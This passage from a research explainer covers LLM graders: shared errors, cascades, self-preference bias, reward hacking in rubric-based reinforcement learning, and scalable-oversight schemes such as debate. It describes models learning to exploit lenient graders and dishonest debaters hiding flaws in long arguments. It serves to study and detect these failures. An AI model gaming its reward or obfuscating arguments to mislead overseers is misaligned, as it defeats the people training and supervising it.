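Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 wrong verdicts in each set about which Jev was most confident, 84 in all. The three language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The graders might agree simply because all of them are harsher than people, so the researchers also estimated the rate for independent errors from how often each model gave that wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label. That rate was 50.3%.

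More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. The pattern isn't limited to Jev, since the budget models repeated 86.5% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with the 47.9% expected if errors were independent. The Decider's errors on the essays were an exception. The language models were also wrong in all 12 of those cases, but they often chose a different wrong level.

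### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger grader

If a cheap grader knows when it is likely to be wrong, it can keep its confident verdicts and pass the rest to a stronger grader. Such an arrangement is called a cascade. Its accuracy differs from the strong grader's only on the verdicts that the cheap grader keeps:

gain over the strong grader = share where only the cheap grader is right − share where only the strong grader is right

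Both shares count kept verdicts as a fraction of all verdicts. Suppose the cheap grader keeps 600 of 1,000 verdicts and gets 540 of them right, while the strong grader is right on 80% of all 1,000. If their errors are independent, the strong grader would get 480 of the kept verdicts right, so the cascade gains 60 correct verdicts. If the strong grader instead repeats 58 of the cheap grader's 60 mistakes and makes 10 of its own, it would get 532 of the kept verdicts right, and the cascade gains only 8.

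| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the strong grader alone | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the cascade | 86% | 80.8% |
| Verdicts that need the strong grader | 40% | 40% |

The cascade saves the same amount of money in both cases. Shared errors remove most of the accuracy gain because the two graders rarely differ on the verdicts the cheap one keeps.

Rao and Callison-Burch found this pattern when they simulated cascades from their recorded verdicts. They chose confidence thresholds on half of the texts and tested them on the other half. Cascades that began with Jev beat the best single grader by at most 1.5 points, and they did worse on six of the nine sets. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, the largest gain in any setup with budget models was 2.7 points. But on seven of the nine sets, a cascade matched the best budget language model for less than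 half its cost, and on chemistry answers it did so for 6.6% of the cost.

Cascades that began with the Decider also gained little, but for a different reason. The Decider was the most accurate single grader on six of the nine sets, so the more expensive model it passed cases to was often less accurate.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) reports a more encouraging result, partly because its system can decline to give a verdict. Mistral 7B first judges which of two replies is better. If its confidence is too low, the system passes the case to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if needed. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system leaves the case undecided. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the system's verdicts matched human judgments more than 80% of the time, which GPT-4 almost never managed on its own. The system decided 79.1% of the cases, and the two cheaper models made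 88.1% of those decisions.

Jung and colleagues use human labels to set the confidence thresholds. For each possible threshold, they count how often the grader disagrees with people on the labelled cases it would keep, then calculate an upper limit for the true disagreement rate. If a grader keeps 300 labelled cases and disagrees with people on 20, the observed rate is 6.7% and the 90% upper limit is about 9%, so that threshold would meet a target of at most 10% disagreement. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and loosens it until the upper limit exceeds the target.

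The system also needs a good measure of confidence, because the models' own probabilities greatly overstated how often people would agree with them. Jung and colleagues instead prompt the grader several times, each time with example judgments from a different human annotator, and treat the case as doubtful if the answers differ. For GPT-4, this roughly halved the average gap between confidence and actual agreement.

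Rao and Callison-Burch require a verdict on every item, while Jung and colleagues measure agreement only on the cases their system decides. If a grader had to decide the remaining 20.9% and agreed with people on half of them, overall agreement would be about 74%. Abstaining is useful when people can take over the undecided cases, but it doesn't give the strong grader knowledge that the weak one lacks. A confidence threshold also can't help if confidence is unrelated to accuracy, as Rao and Callison-Burch found for Jev on the learners' essays. The guarantee applies only to cases like the labelled ones.

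### Agreement on models and on single answers

Averaging can hide how much graders disagree. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade the work of 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The graders ranked the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99, but they agreed less on single answers. There, their scores had an average correlation of 0.72, and the intraclass correlation, which also counts differences in leniency, was 0.67. The models were fairly easy to rank because they ranged from base models, which have had no training in following instructions, to some of the strongest open models.

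Much of the agreement came from using the same rubric. When each grader wrote its own, the correlation on single answers averaged about 0.24 for the two models tested. When the graders shared five headings, such as structure and style, but still wrote their own criteria, the correlation rose to about 0.62. The increase is 62% of the higher figure, so Song and colleagues attribute 62% of the agreement to the rubric's structure.

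The researchers argue that graders often agree because they reward the same surface features. In one example, a model wrote an investor pitch for a company that would sell school tutoring in China, where a 2021 policy had banned such businesses. Claude gave the pitch 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini gave it 9.9, and both praised its presentation. When the researchers asked the graders to recall relevant knowledge and write their own rubrics before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini still gave 9.9.

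The example shows a shared oversight, but the wider argument is less certain. Agreement fell across the study when graders were asked for knowledge, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that the earlier agreement was shallow. But the graders were also writing separate rubrics, and the researchers' test showed that this alone can lower agreement. The study had no human labels, so it can't establish which scores were more accurate.

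A change of grader can also shrink a difference between systems without reversing it. In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared memory systems for AI agents, then had the verdicts checked by two graders from another company, which agreed with the original grader 81–86% of the time. One system's lead in applying remembered rules narrowed from 45 points to 35–40, and another's lead in following demonstrated procedures fell from 33 points to 4–16. Because each test had only 20 scenarios, the researchers don't interpret differences below about 15 points, so with a different grader they might not have treated the second lead as meaningful.

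### Graders that mark their own answers

A model that grades its own work is likely to repeat whatever misunderstanding caused the original mistake. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether narrow yes/no criteria prevent this. They used two benchmarks on which a program can determine the right verdict. One checks instructions such as "no commas", and the other runs tests on code. Twelve models wrote answers and graded everyone's, and the researchers compared how often each one wrongly passed failed criteria:

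self-preference ratio = rate of wrong passes for its own answers / average rate for unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a grader that is lenient towards everyone can still have a ratio of 1. On the code tests, 8 of the 12 graders had ratios clearly above 1, including 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. On the simple instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant.

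GPT-5's ratio is high partly because it rarely passed other models' faulty code. Its own mistakes may also have been harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues tested this by grouping answers by how accurately all 12 graders judged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups where some of its own answers had failed tests. But gpt-oss-120b's ratio fell from 6 to about 1 on the hardest answers, so difficulty explains some of its apparent self-preference.

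A grader's preference for its own answers can be large enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 5 points higher, out of 100, than its scoring of other models would predict, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 11 points higher. These figures are less certain than those for code because the reference was a majority vote of five models. Lin found no such preference, but gave the graders official answers for many of the questions.

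Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference when models graded with rubrics than when they chose the better of two answers. Grading one criterion per call gave slightly more self-preference than grading all the criteria together, a small drawback of lowering the decision load. A majority vote of five models from different companies reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it, and didn't lower accuracy.

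### When the human labels may be wrong

When graders agree with each other but not with the human labels, the graders may be right. Suppose two graders answer yes/no questions correctly 95% of the time, human labels are correct 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. The graders would agree with each other on 90.5% of questions, but each would agree with the labels on only 77%. Accurate graders and noisy labels can produce the same gap that Rao and Callison-Burch found.

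The data partly support this objection. On four of the six sets with several human raters, the graders matched the labels better than one rater matched the others. Of Jev's 72 confident errors in those six sets, 62 were on items the raters had disagreed about. On some of these, the language models may have given the same answer as Jev because it was reasonable. The 96.0% is strong evidence that different graders reach the same verdicts, but weaker evidence that those verdicts are wrong.

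Human raters may also follow conventions that aren't in the rubric. They put 36% of the scores for learners' essays in the top two levels, while Jev and the language models put no more than 4% there. The raters may have learned from training or examples what a strong learner's essay looks like, while the graders had only short descriptions of each level. A grader can therefore apply the rubric sensibly and still disagree with the raters. Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain why the Decider came much closer to the raters' scores. It exactly matched 51.0% of the essay labels, about as often as one rater matched the others (51.4%).

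Experts can disagree just as much when the stakes are high. Nagl describes a German mock law exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each script, and the highest and lowest marks differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale. In a study of Thai bar exam answers, the grading rules left a question open, and the three examiners read them differently. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading. Agreement with the majority label would count as accuracy here, even though the minority reading was also defensible.

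Other departures are harder to defend. In a Polish study that Nagl reviews, a model grader received the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, then gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors and given them 8 to 37 points. A rule stating which errors should fail an answer might have helped, but nobody tested that.

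### Finding errors that graders share

Comparing graders with each other can't reveal a mistake they all make, so testing for shared errors requires a judgment from another source. The easiest source is a set of answers written to be clearly good or clearly bad, like the official and blank answer sheets in Lin's study. According to Nagl, examiners do something similar with human graders, hiding scripts with known scores among the real ones to catch graders who become too strict or too lenient.

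Han and Kim wrote 30 such answers and found a shared error before their main experiment. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply doesn't ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both marked it as met for a reply made up entirely of questions. Haiku correctly explained that the reply should fail, so it had interpreted the criterion correctly but given the wrong verdict.

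Answers with obvious faults don't show how graders handle subtle ones, and expert labels are more useful for the subtle ones. Experts usually review the cases on which graders disagree, but they can find errors the graders share by checking a random sample of the verdicts on which they agree. If 5% of those verdicts are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If experts check 100 and find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The experts should grade without seeing the models' verdicts, since Nagl notes that seeing another grade tends to influence a person's own. Having several experts label each item also makes it possible to distinguish clear errors from reasonable disagreements.

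For some criteria, a program can supply the right verdict by counting words or running code, and it doesn't share a language model's misconceptions or a human rater's unwritten habits. Such checks leave out qualities like clarity and tact, and they cover only what their programmers thought to test. The results also need to be broken down by which model wrote each answer, because overall accuracy can hide a grader's leniency toward its own work. In Pombal and colleagues' study, GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of the code tests but was far more likely to pass faulty code if it had written the code itself.

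## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a weak grader?

In reinforcement learning, unlike in benchmark scoring, a grader's mistakes change the model being graded. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reports that developers already train production models such as DeepSeek-V4 partly on rubric-based rewards.

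### From verdicts to rewards

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn verdicts into a reward with a version of the checklist score that allows for penalties:

R = (Σ₊ wᵢvᵢ + Σ₋ |wᵢ|(1 − vᵢ)) / Σ |wᵢ|

As before, v is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe things an answer should contain. The second covers criteria with negative weights, which describe things it should avoid. The training method, GRPO, then compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt:

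advantage = (R − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes four replies about the orbiter, and each meets three of the four checklist questions. None mentions that NASA's own checks failed to catch the mismatch, but one says that the loss surprised NASA, and a weak grader accepts this. That reply gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.75, so their advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. The model learns only from the grader's mistake, since correct verdicts would have made all four rewards equal. Giving the fourth question less weight wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation would bring the advantage back to 1.73. Uneven leniency is therefore more harmful than uniform leniency, since the model would have learned nothing from the mistake if the grader had made it on all four replies.

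Agreement measured before training is an average over the answers that the untrained model writes. If 2% of those answers contain a phrase that earns false credit, and the grader makes no other mistakes, it grades 98% of answers correctly. But if each training step raises the odds of the phrase by 2%, about half of the answers contain it after 200 steps, and the grader misgrades every answer that does. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises while the quality it is supposed to measure stays the same or falls.

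In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately by training Qwen3-4B on a rubric score plus a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as a particular word, a blessing or praise for the answer itself. In six of eight runs, the total reward kept climbing while the rubric score without the bonus levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

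The model began to exploit blessings in health answers after 68 training steps, but took 478 to begin exploiting self-praise in an instruction-following task. It usually began exploiting a feature sooner if early answers containing that feature also tended to be good. In the two runs without hacking, the feature may have been too rare for the model to learn to use it. Training may therefore not reveal all of a grader's weaknesses.

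### A weak and a strong grader in training

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the weaknesses that graders already have. Before training, they had candidate graders judge Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They compared the graders' verdicts with the majority verdict of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Wrong credits in the table are a share of all verdicts.

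| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Wrong credits, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong credits, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-OSS-20B came within two points of GPT-OSS-120B. But Mahmoud and colleagues trained models only with GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one, so their study doesn't show whether GPT-OSS-20B's agreement would have lasted during training. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) did train with GPT-OSS-20B in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. A Qwen3 8B model trained on its verdicts scored 0.37 on HealthBench, compared with 0.46 for one trained on Grok 4.20's, although GPT-OSS-20B had agreed more closely than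 Grok 4.20 with the reference graders beforehand.

To follow errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the model had just learned. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training grader now credited but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

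| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These rates are much higher than the shares of wrong credits before training, partly because the untrained model met few criteria. The panel gave it about 25% of the available reward in medicine. If an answer meets 25 of 100 criteria, and the grader misses 7 of those and wrongly credits 10 others, then 10 of its 28 credits, or 36%, are wrong. A similar calculation gives about 43% in science, well below the 63% at the start. This reasoning can't explain the rise in either subject.

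Training with the weak grader improved the model at first. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, when the model trained with the strong grader scored 0.316. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising even as these scores fell. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same growth in exploitation under the weak grader.

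In training, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, although its macro-F1 was only four to six points lower in a conventional test against labels from medical experts (76.3) and science experts (74.5). Some of these "false" credits may have been correct, because the panel members scored only 79 to 81 on the same labels. The researchers also trained each combination only once.

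### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs and sorted them by the requirement the grader failed to enforce. The table shows how each kind of error could arise with replies about the orbiter.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the reply says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names both units and says which team used each | "The teams mixed up pound-force seconds and newton-seconds." |
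| Treating an inference as a statement | 34.6% | States that NASA's checks failed to catch the mismatch | "The mismatch led to the loss of the spacecraft." |
| Accepting a related topic as the claim | 29.4% | Identifies the quantity as thruster impulse | "The error concerned the thrusters' fuel use." |

The proportions were similar for both graders and hardly changed during training. The researchers conclude that the errors reflect general limits of rubric grading, which would fit earlier evidence that different graders make the same mistakes. But GPT-5.4 described every failure and a smaller model from the same family sorted the descriptions, so some of the similarity may come from how those two models described and sorted the errors.

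### Two graders that disagree in one direction

GPT-4o-mini's leniency also appears in Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (not Thakur and colleagues' 2024 study with the same main title). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with two graders that each read the whole rubric and rated answers from 1 to 5, and they excluded an answer from training when its two ratings were too far apart. In four runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, they excluded about a quarter of 25,600 answers. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.61% of the excluded answers.

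One prompt asked whether it could be right to override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override the refusal, but the answer said doing so could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99 and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. Another answer correctly named the hormone motilin but left out a second item marked essential in the rubric. GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.00 and DeepSeek gave it 2.63. No human checked the thousands of other disagreements, so the 99.61% shows which grader was more lenient, not how often it was wrong.

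When one grader is too lenient, averaging its score with another grader's only halves the undeserved part of the reward. Training on the average of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's and DeepSeek-V3.1's scores led to a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training with each alone. The result rose to 0.347 after setting aside the 5% of answers on which the two graders disagreed most. The best result, 0.364, came from pairing DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini, setting aside disagreements, and giving more weight to the more confident grader. That pair cost $4.46 per run, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o, which led to a score of 0.335.

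The method is sensitive to the cut-off. In tests on a smaller set of questions, setting aside 14% of answers gave a score of 0.251, below the untrained model's 0.266. The method can also discard an answer that one grader has correctly marked as unsafe, and it misses errors that both graders make.

The choice of grader for the final evaluation also affects the scores. GPT-4o-mini supplied both training rewards and the HealthBench scores above. When the researchers regraded the answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, the score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini alone as grader fell from 33.9 to 30.8 on a 100-point scale, while that of the model trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 33.8 to 33.2. The two-grader method still scored highest, at 35.5.

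### Cheap graders that trained well

Plesner and colleagues found that cheap graders often work well in training. They trained Qwen3 models with 12 graders on medical, legal and financial tasks, then had three frontier models score the results. Models trained with Gemma 4 26B scored an average of one point below those trained with the best grader in each test, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Gemma's verdicts cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6 as the researchers used it for evaluation. But they chose Gemma after seeing the results, and never trained a model with Opus as the grader.

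Agreement before training helped identify the worst graders but didn't reliably rank the rest. On the hard HealthBench questions, LFM2 24B had an F1 of only 0.54, and a small model trained on LFM2's verdicts ended well below its starting score. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. Training with Gemma as the grader gave one of the best results, while training with Qwen3 8B left models worse than before.

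These results don't rule out every kind of reward hacking, because the frontier models also used rubrics to evaluate the trained models. These graders could catch false credit, but might miss a decline in qualities the rubrics didn't cover.

### Qualities the checklist omits

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader to those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Their overall rating fell by 1.02.

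The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and only 8.6% on criteria that require the absence of something, such as false statements. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. Meeting more presence criteria was associated with more false claims but not a higher error rate, so the main problem seems to be that the model made more claims.

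The instructions for grading without a rubric may have widened the gap, because graders had to rate conciseness and score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give absence criteria 22.5% of the weight, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. This fits the explanation, though HealthBench differs in other ways too.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline in medicine. Rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physicians' criteria that the training hadn't used, which covered whether the answer suited the user. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text. The pattern didn't hold in every subject,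 as two graders without a rubric preferred the trained model's creative writing and dialogue but disagreed about its science answers.

### Code checks and narrower evidence

When a program can check a criterion, the grader doesn't have to decide whether a response is right. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model only extracts a value from a response to a question about an image, and a program compares that value with the correct one. The language model sees neither the image nor the correct value, because it might otherwise fill in a value that the response never gave.

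The researchers tested these safeguards on ordinary answers and on answers designed to cause mistakes. The last two columns show how often the grader wrongly gave credit.

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Answers with no final choice | Adversarial answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Grader also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| No limits on what the grader sees | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
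| No code checks | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The setups were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers. The safeguards reduced false credit by a few percentage points, but 18% of adversarial answers still received it. Models trained with the full system scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than models trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The full system also used more detailed criteria and withheld the reward when an answer failed an essential one, so the safeguards may account for only part of that gain.

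### Stopping early

If a model improves before it starts to exploit the grader, stopping in time keeps most of the improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no strong grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

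The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write what it would have written if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak grader, the gap levelled off or reversed while the training reward kept rising. But the panel's score comes from the same rubric, so stopping training at the gap's peak doesn't protect qualities that the rubric omits.

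Wang and colleagues instead had an AI agent compare answers from different stages of training. The agent placed the start of hacking inside the reference range in four of six runs and was off by five or six steps in the other two. Monitors that looked at one step at a time failed to detect the hacking in three of the six runs. Each run had a single planted bias, which may be easier to spot than the mixture of biases in an ordinary grader.

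### Splitting compound criteria

Splitting compound criteria prevents a grader from giving full credit to an answer that meets only part of one. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this change, which at best would remove the 36% of false credits that came from compound criteria. It could also create a new problem, because rubrics can give partial credit to confidently wrong answers. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) warns of this and recommends making each criterion the smallest *meaningful* unit instead of the smallest possible one.

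*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how separate criteria can mislead training. When the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases, naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model can therefore make up for a missing recommendation by naming extra items it hasn't analysed.

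Rewarding a model only when it meets all of a set of related criteria changes this incentive. Suppose a model gives the right emergency advice 20% of the time and, independently, a reminder to drink water 50% of the time. If the reward is the equally weighted average of the two, raising either rate by 40 percentage points adds 0.20 to the expected reward. If the model must do both to get any reward, the same increase adds 0.20 for the advice but only 0.08 for the reminder, because the reminder counts only when the advice is also right.

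Grouping the medical criteria this way, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, while cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none. But the grader gave one verdict for each group, which brings back the compound judgments that weak graders get wrong. The grader could instead judge each requirement separately, and a program could combine the verdicts so that the model still gets no reward for an incomplete group. The study didn't test this, and wrong rejections would add up because an answer would have to pass every check.

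Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each training step, which makes a fixed template less effective and needs no extra grader calls. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. Dropping criteria can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, which requires a new criterion or a separate rule. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups the criteria and cancels a group's credit if the answer has a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained this way scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, up from 26.0 with ordinary rubric training but still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

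## Can narrow checks be used to supervise models stronger than the overseer?

The weak graders described so far had help from a more knowledgeable source. Lin's graders had official answers, the small models in *RocketEval* had checklists from GPT-4o, and Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of frontier models to show where GPT-4o-mini went wrong. An overseer who supervises the most capable model available may have none of this help. If only that model can answer a question, nobody has a trusted reference answer. The model may have to split up its own work, because nobody else understands it well enough. And no stronger grader exists to check the overseer's verdicts.

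### Amplification and debate

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed two ways to supervise a model stronger than its overseer through small judgments. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced one of them, iterated amplification, in which a person and copies of an AI model work out answers that none of them could reach alone. To decide which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, for example, the person asks the copies narrower questions, such as what each design would cost and which districts it would serve badly, then weighs the answers and reaches a verdict. Training teaches the model to give that verdict when it gets the original question on its own. The improved model can answer harder subquestions, so the person can repeat the process with harder questions.

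At first the model answers at random and can only learn to copy the person's simplest answers. If every cycle works, the model ends up giving roughly the answers that a huge team of people would reach by dividing the work among themselves. Each cycle only has to produce somewhat better answers than the model gives alone, so the division doesn't have to be efficient.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five computing tasks. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after repeating the same shuffle dozens of times. To find its position after 32 shuffles, the model can find its position after 16, then work out where an item starting there would be after 16 more. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers. They needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. But a fixed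 program did the splitting, so the results don't show whether people can usefully split real questions like the one about transit.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a contest instead. Two models each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human overseer decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 100, and one debater, Alice, says 26, which is one too many. She then has to give a count for each half of the range, and says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 up. Her opponent, Bob, disputes the 11, so Alice splits it into 6 below 75 and 5 from 75 up. Bob disputes the 5, and so on. After at most seven halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number, say 91, is prime. The overseer finds that 91 is 7 × 13, so Bob wins.

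The overseer only had to add small numbers and check one candidate. A range of a billion numbers would take 30 halvings. If Alice had given the right count, she could have given the right count for every part too, and Bob would have had no error to point out. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that, in debates generally, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In theory, debate can greatly extend what an overseer can judge. An overseer who checks a proposed answer with no opponent to challenge it can only handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Debate with perfect play covers PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In a first experiment, two programs argued about which digit a picture showed, with one defending a wrong digit. They argued by revealing six pixels to an image classifier, which was right 59.4% of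 the time on its own and 88.9% with the debate.

### Can people make the small judgments?

Both methods assume that the final judgments are easy and the overseer gets them right. In the debate about primes, Alice would win if the overseer misjudged 91. In amplification, a mistake in weighing cost against coverage enters the model's training data, and later cycles build on it. Irving and colleagues also worry that people may reject good arguments against something they already believe. In a dispute over a long proof, the overseer might have to check an inference without understanding the terms in it.

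People have found it difficult to judge one step of an argument without seeing the rest. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes experiments from 2020 in which each participant saw only one step. The participants caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate when several small checks can replace one large check. Their method needs upper limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person checking makes a mistake. More checks catch more false claims, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. Suppose an AI model claims that a conference schedule meets all of its 1,000 requirements, and a person checks some of them at random, getting each check right 99% of the time.

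| Requirements the schedule breaks | Checks needed for about a 95% chance of reaching a broken one | Chance that a faultless schedule passes that many checks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 87% |
| 10 | 260 | 7% |

Small checks work well only when a false claim has many faults. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, five quick random tests of a matrix multiplication meet both error targets, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort does not. The example relies on assumptions about how demanding each task is for a person, which the study's simulations can't confirm because they used only AI models.

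### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can exploit this weakness. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates about physics problems between people, with other people as judges. A debater defending a wrong answer could often give a long argument in which nearly every step was true. The opponent knew the conclusion was false but couldn't find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

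Their simplest example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, even when finding its factors is impractical. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, they could factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones, and nearly all of the resulting claims will be true.

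Suppose each division of a false claim produces one true claim and one false one, and neither debater can tell which is which. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 small claims, one of which is false. An overseer would have to check 973 claims for a 95% chance of finding the false one. A sound argument of the same length would look identical in almost any sample. The honest debater can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

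Agreement between graders doesn't protect against this. Two graders could both accept all 1,024 claims and be right about 99.9% of them, yet both would accept a false conclusion. Amplification has an equivalent problem when the model can't answer some of the subquestions. Its answers may look plausible, and the overseer may have to go through the whole tree of questions to find out that they are wrong.

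Barnes and Christiano don't expect the factoring example to cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, and similar dishonest arguments seemed possible for every question they had studied. The judge also often had to be at least 99% sure of a small claim to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably too much to ask. They conclude that overseers may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw or that hold unless many steps are wrong.

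### Prover-estimator debate

The original debate proposal assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could therefore find any flaw. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent with far more. But the debaters have to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check, which loses much of the benefit of narrowing a dispute to one point.

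Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the narrowing but no longer require the honest side to find the flaw. One model, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. A second model, the estimator, says how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can settle the last one. In that final round, the prover's reward is

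reward = s × (t − p)

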